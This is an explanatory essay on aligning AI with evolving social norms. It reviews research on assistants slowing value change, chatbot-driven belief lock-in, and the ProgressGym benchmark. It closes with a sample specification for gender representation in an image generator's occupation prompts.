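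Bender and colleagues have a better argument that keeping the old standard also takes a side. The #MeToo movement changed many people's ideas of what counts as inappropriate sexual behaviour. A developer who builds a definition of such behaviour into software has to agree with some people and disagree with others. Bender and colleagues call this "necessarily political", even if the developer keeps the old definition. But following social movements isn't neutral either. As they also point out, the press ignores many peaceful protests, so a model that learns from published text will mostly follow the movements that get attention.

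### How assistants could slow change

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind modelled how personal assistants could hold people to their old values. In their model, some set of values suits current conditions best, and users gradually learn it from experience. Each assistant keeps a running average of the values its user has held, and conversations with it move the user's values back towards that average.

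If conditions change at a steady rate, the model's equations put a single user this many time steps behind:

lag = (1 + α/λ) / w

Here *w* is how fast the user learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant pulls and λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user. With the paper's default values, having an assistant increases the user's lag from 20 steps to 40. If the pull is four times as strong, the lag rises to 100 steps. If the pull stays at its default but the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24.

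The effect can spread if institutions respond to public opinion. If they respond as fast as users learn, conditions would change half as fast without assistants as they would under outside forces alone, and a third as fast with the default assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

Under a proposal called "adaptive alignment", the assistant pulls less and updates faster when the user's values are far from the ones that suit current conditions. This works in the simulation because the program already contains the best values. A real assistant would have to know what values people ought to have now, which is in dispute.

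Any delay also counts as a loss in the model. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making ethical prescriptions, and accept that resisting a social change can be a moral necessity. If a society were moving towards persecution, an assistant that slowed its users' adoption of new norms would help them.

An assistant that ignored its user's past and followed its developer's values would create a different problem. In an extension of the model, those values pull separate communities towards a single standard, even when the communities have little influence on each other.

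### When would beliefs lock in?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, asked when a loop between people and a chatbot would trap everyone in a false belief. In their model, each user observes some fact imperfectly and tells the chatbot what they think. The chatbot combines everyone's views and reports the result. Users treat this as independent evidence, although it contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The chatbot then learns from their new opinions, and the double-counting continues.

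The outcome depends on one product:

number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot

A trust of 1 means giving the other's opinion as much weight as your own. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, they are certain to miss it. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when trust is just above 0.1 in both directions. In practice, the threshold may be harder to reach, because people can check facts elsewhere and may trust a chatbot less when it combines the views of a larger group.

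This result holds only if there is a truth that people can miss. On moral questions, a relativist could say that a society that settled on one view wouldn't be wrong, but it would still have lost the people most likely to change its mind.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in among 167,062 people who used ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers had data for three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, and variety did turn downwards at all three.

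That pattern fits the hypothesis, but something else might have changed on those dates. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, their main measure still declined, but the decline fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. Falling variety is also a much weaker effect than lock-in, since people can discuss fewer ideas for a while and then return to others.

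### Training on nine centuries

A year earlier, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, had tried to design tasks that let engineers score how well a system follows and anticipates moral change. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, laws and other texts dated from 1221 to 2022, nearly all in English. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3 further on that century's texts. These 18 models stand in for people of the time. When asked how God is related to the king, the large thirteenth-century model answers that God is the ultimate ruler, even over the king, while the twenty-first-century one answers that it depends on the culture and religion.

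To compare values, the researchers asked each model 5,104 questions, such as whether a student who missed an assignment should accept the situation or invent a family tragedy. They convert the answers into a list of 19 numbers covering deception, loyalty, religious or scientific views of the world, and other topics. They then compare two lists using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the lists point in the same direction and equals 1 when the directions are identical.

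| Task | What the AI has to do | Best score | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Match each century's values as they arrive | 7.03 | 8 |
| Predict | Learn from the same information, but match later centuries too | 31.7 | 45 |
| Co-evolve | Learn from the human stand-in while influencing it, so that it ends up close to later centuries | 39.0 | 45 |

In the co-evolve task, the researchers train the human stand-in on the next century's answers and then on the AI's answers, so both sets affect the stand-in's values.

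Forecasting hardly helped. The best score on the prediction task came from a method that retrained on each century's preferences as they arrived, without forecasting. The best forecasting method scored 31.3 on that task. A forecasting method scored highest on the co-evolve task, but the best method without forecasting was close behind, at 38.6. The researchers describe these results as exploratory.

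The scores are hard to interpret, even though they look high. Some basic moral values hardly differed between the models for different centuries, so an AI that never changed might also score well, and the published results don't include one for comparison. Like the models tuned on old novels, the stand-ins had already learned from modern text. Another modern model also cleaned up the historical texts and modernized their English. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-ins have limited ability to reflect historical trends.

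### Does later mean better?

ProgressGym describes its approach as "strictly value-neutral" and says it makes no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. It is neutral in that nobody told the system in advance to favour, say, equality over loyalty, but two of the three tasks give higher scores for resembling the values of later centuries.

Suppose there are three centuries. An AI whose values perfectly match those of the last century has similarities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 to the first, second and third centuries. An AI that perfectly matches the first century has similarities of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. For each century, the scoring rule takes the AI's highest similarity to that century or any later one, and adds these up. The AI with the latest values gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the AI with the earliest gets 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4.

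The rule therefore treats any change as progress. If racial theories became more respectable from one century to the next, an AI that anticipated the shift could earn extra points. A relativist might accept this as a way of scoring forecasts, but a realist would want an independent reason to think the later view was better.

Extending trends also can't produce new moral concepts, which Qiu and colleagues suspect have driven much of past progress. American activists began using the term "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, and no projection from 1960s polls would have produced it.

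*The Specification Trap* raises a similar problem for companies that plan to keep a system's values current by repeatedly retraining it. The paper argues that the system still has a fixed target between updates, and that updating faster isn't enough because the process must also be able to change the framework people use to describe values. For example, a company that updated its figures for "rudeness at work" every week could still miss harassment.

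### A specification for one kind of prompt

These arguments favour treating changes in fact differently from changes in moral opinion. When the facts change, a system should usually follow quickly, because anyone can check the new figures. When moral opinion changes, the company should review its standard but not automatically adopt the new opinion. A moral realist can accept this because opinion is evidence of what is right, and most relativists can accept it because one survey is a poor measure of a society's norms.

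The following example is for an image generator used in the United States. It covers prompts for one adult in a named occupation, such as "a plumber", when the user doesn't specify a gender, place or date.

| Entry | Example | What evidence can settle | What needs a value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | People who do the job in the United States | How many there are and which source counts them best | Why to use the user's country and not the world |
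| Date | Latest annual labour statistics | Whether the figures are current | Whether an undated prompt should mean the present |
| Categories | People who look like women, people who look like men, and unclear | How often annotators agree | Whether these groups are enough |
| Target | The workforce share, with at least 20% women and 20% men | The workforce share, and roughly how pictures affect beliefs | Whether to have a minimum and how high to set it |
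| Tolerance | Five points either way, in 1,000 pictures | How often chance alone would cause a failure | How large a miss matters |
| Who may revise it | Staff update statistics, and an outside panel decides everything else | What affected groups and the public think | Who sits on the panel and whose objections count |
| What triggers revision | New statistics, two surveys in a row showing a shift of at least five points, or three years without a review | Whether any of these has happened | How much change deserves a review |

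The 20% minimum is the most disputable entry. Women are about 2% of American plumbers, so the generator would show ten times as many as the workforce standard calls for. The minimum is meant to let users sometimes see a woman do the job, without implying that half of all plumbers are women.

Evidence can help estimate how much unrepresentative pictures would distort people's beliefs. Under Kay and colleagues' model, one page of pictures showing 20% women plumbers instead of 2% would raise people's estimates of women's share of the occupation by a little over one percentage point, though years of such pictures could have a larger effect. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether making women plumbers visible justifies a small error in what people believe.

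The tolerance is easier to test. A generator that had exactly a 20% chance of drawing a woman in each picture would still be off by more than five points in about one in six batches of 100 pictures. With 1,000 pictures, that would almost never happen by chance, so the auditor could treat a failure as real.

The panel needs a fair way to make decisions, but people also disagree about what is fair. Gabriel and Keeling have proposed aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one true set of values. Großmann considers this more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Stanczak and colleagues argue that developers can't specify everything in advance, so they should involve a wide range of people in filling the gaps. The company could start by publishing each decision with its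 reasons and any dissent, so that a later panel can see what the earlier one was unsure about.

When surveys trigger a review, the panel should ask why opinion moved. People may have learned something new about the job, or they may have become used to the generator's pictures. The company could test the second explanation by showing randomly chosen users a different mix of pictures for several months and then asking all users the same questions. Without such a test, the panel could mistake the generator's influence for independent public support.

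Suppose that by 2029 women are 6% of plumbers, and two surveys in a row show more Americans saying that pictures of workers should match the workforce. The new statistics don't change the target for plumbers, because 6% is still below the minimum, but the survey results mean the panel has to review that minimum. If the panel keeps the minimum, it has to explain why it disagrees with the public. If it drops the minimum, the target for women falls from 20% to 6%, and a generator that passed its last audit by drawing 20% women will fail the next one even though it hasn't changed.
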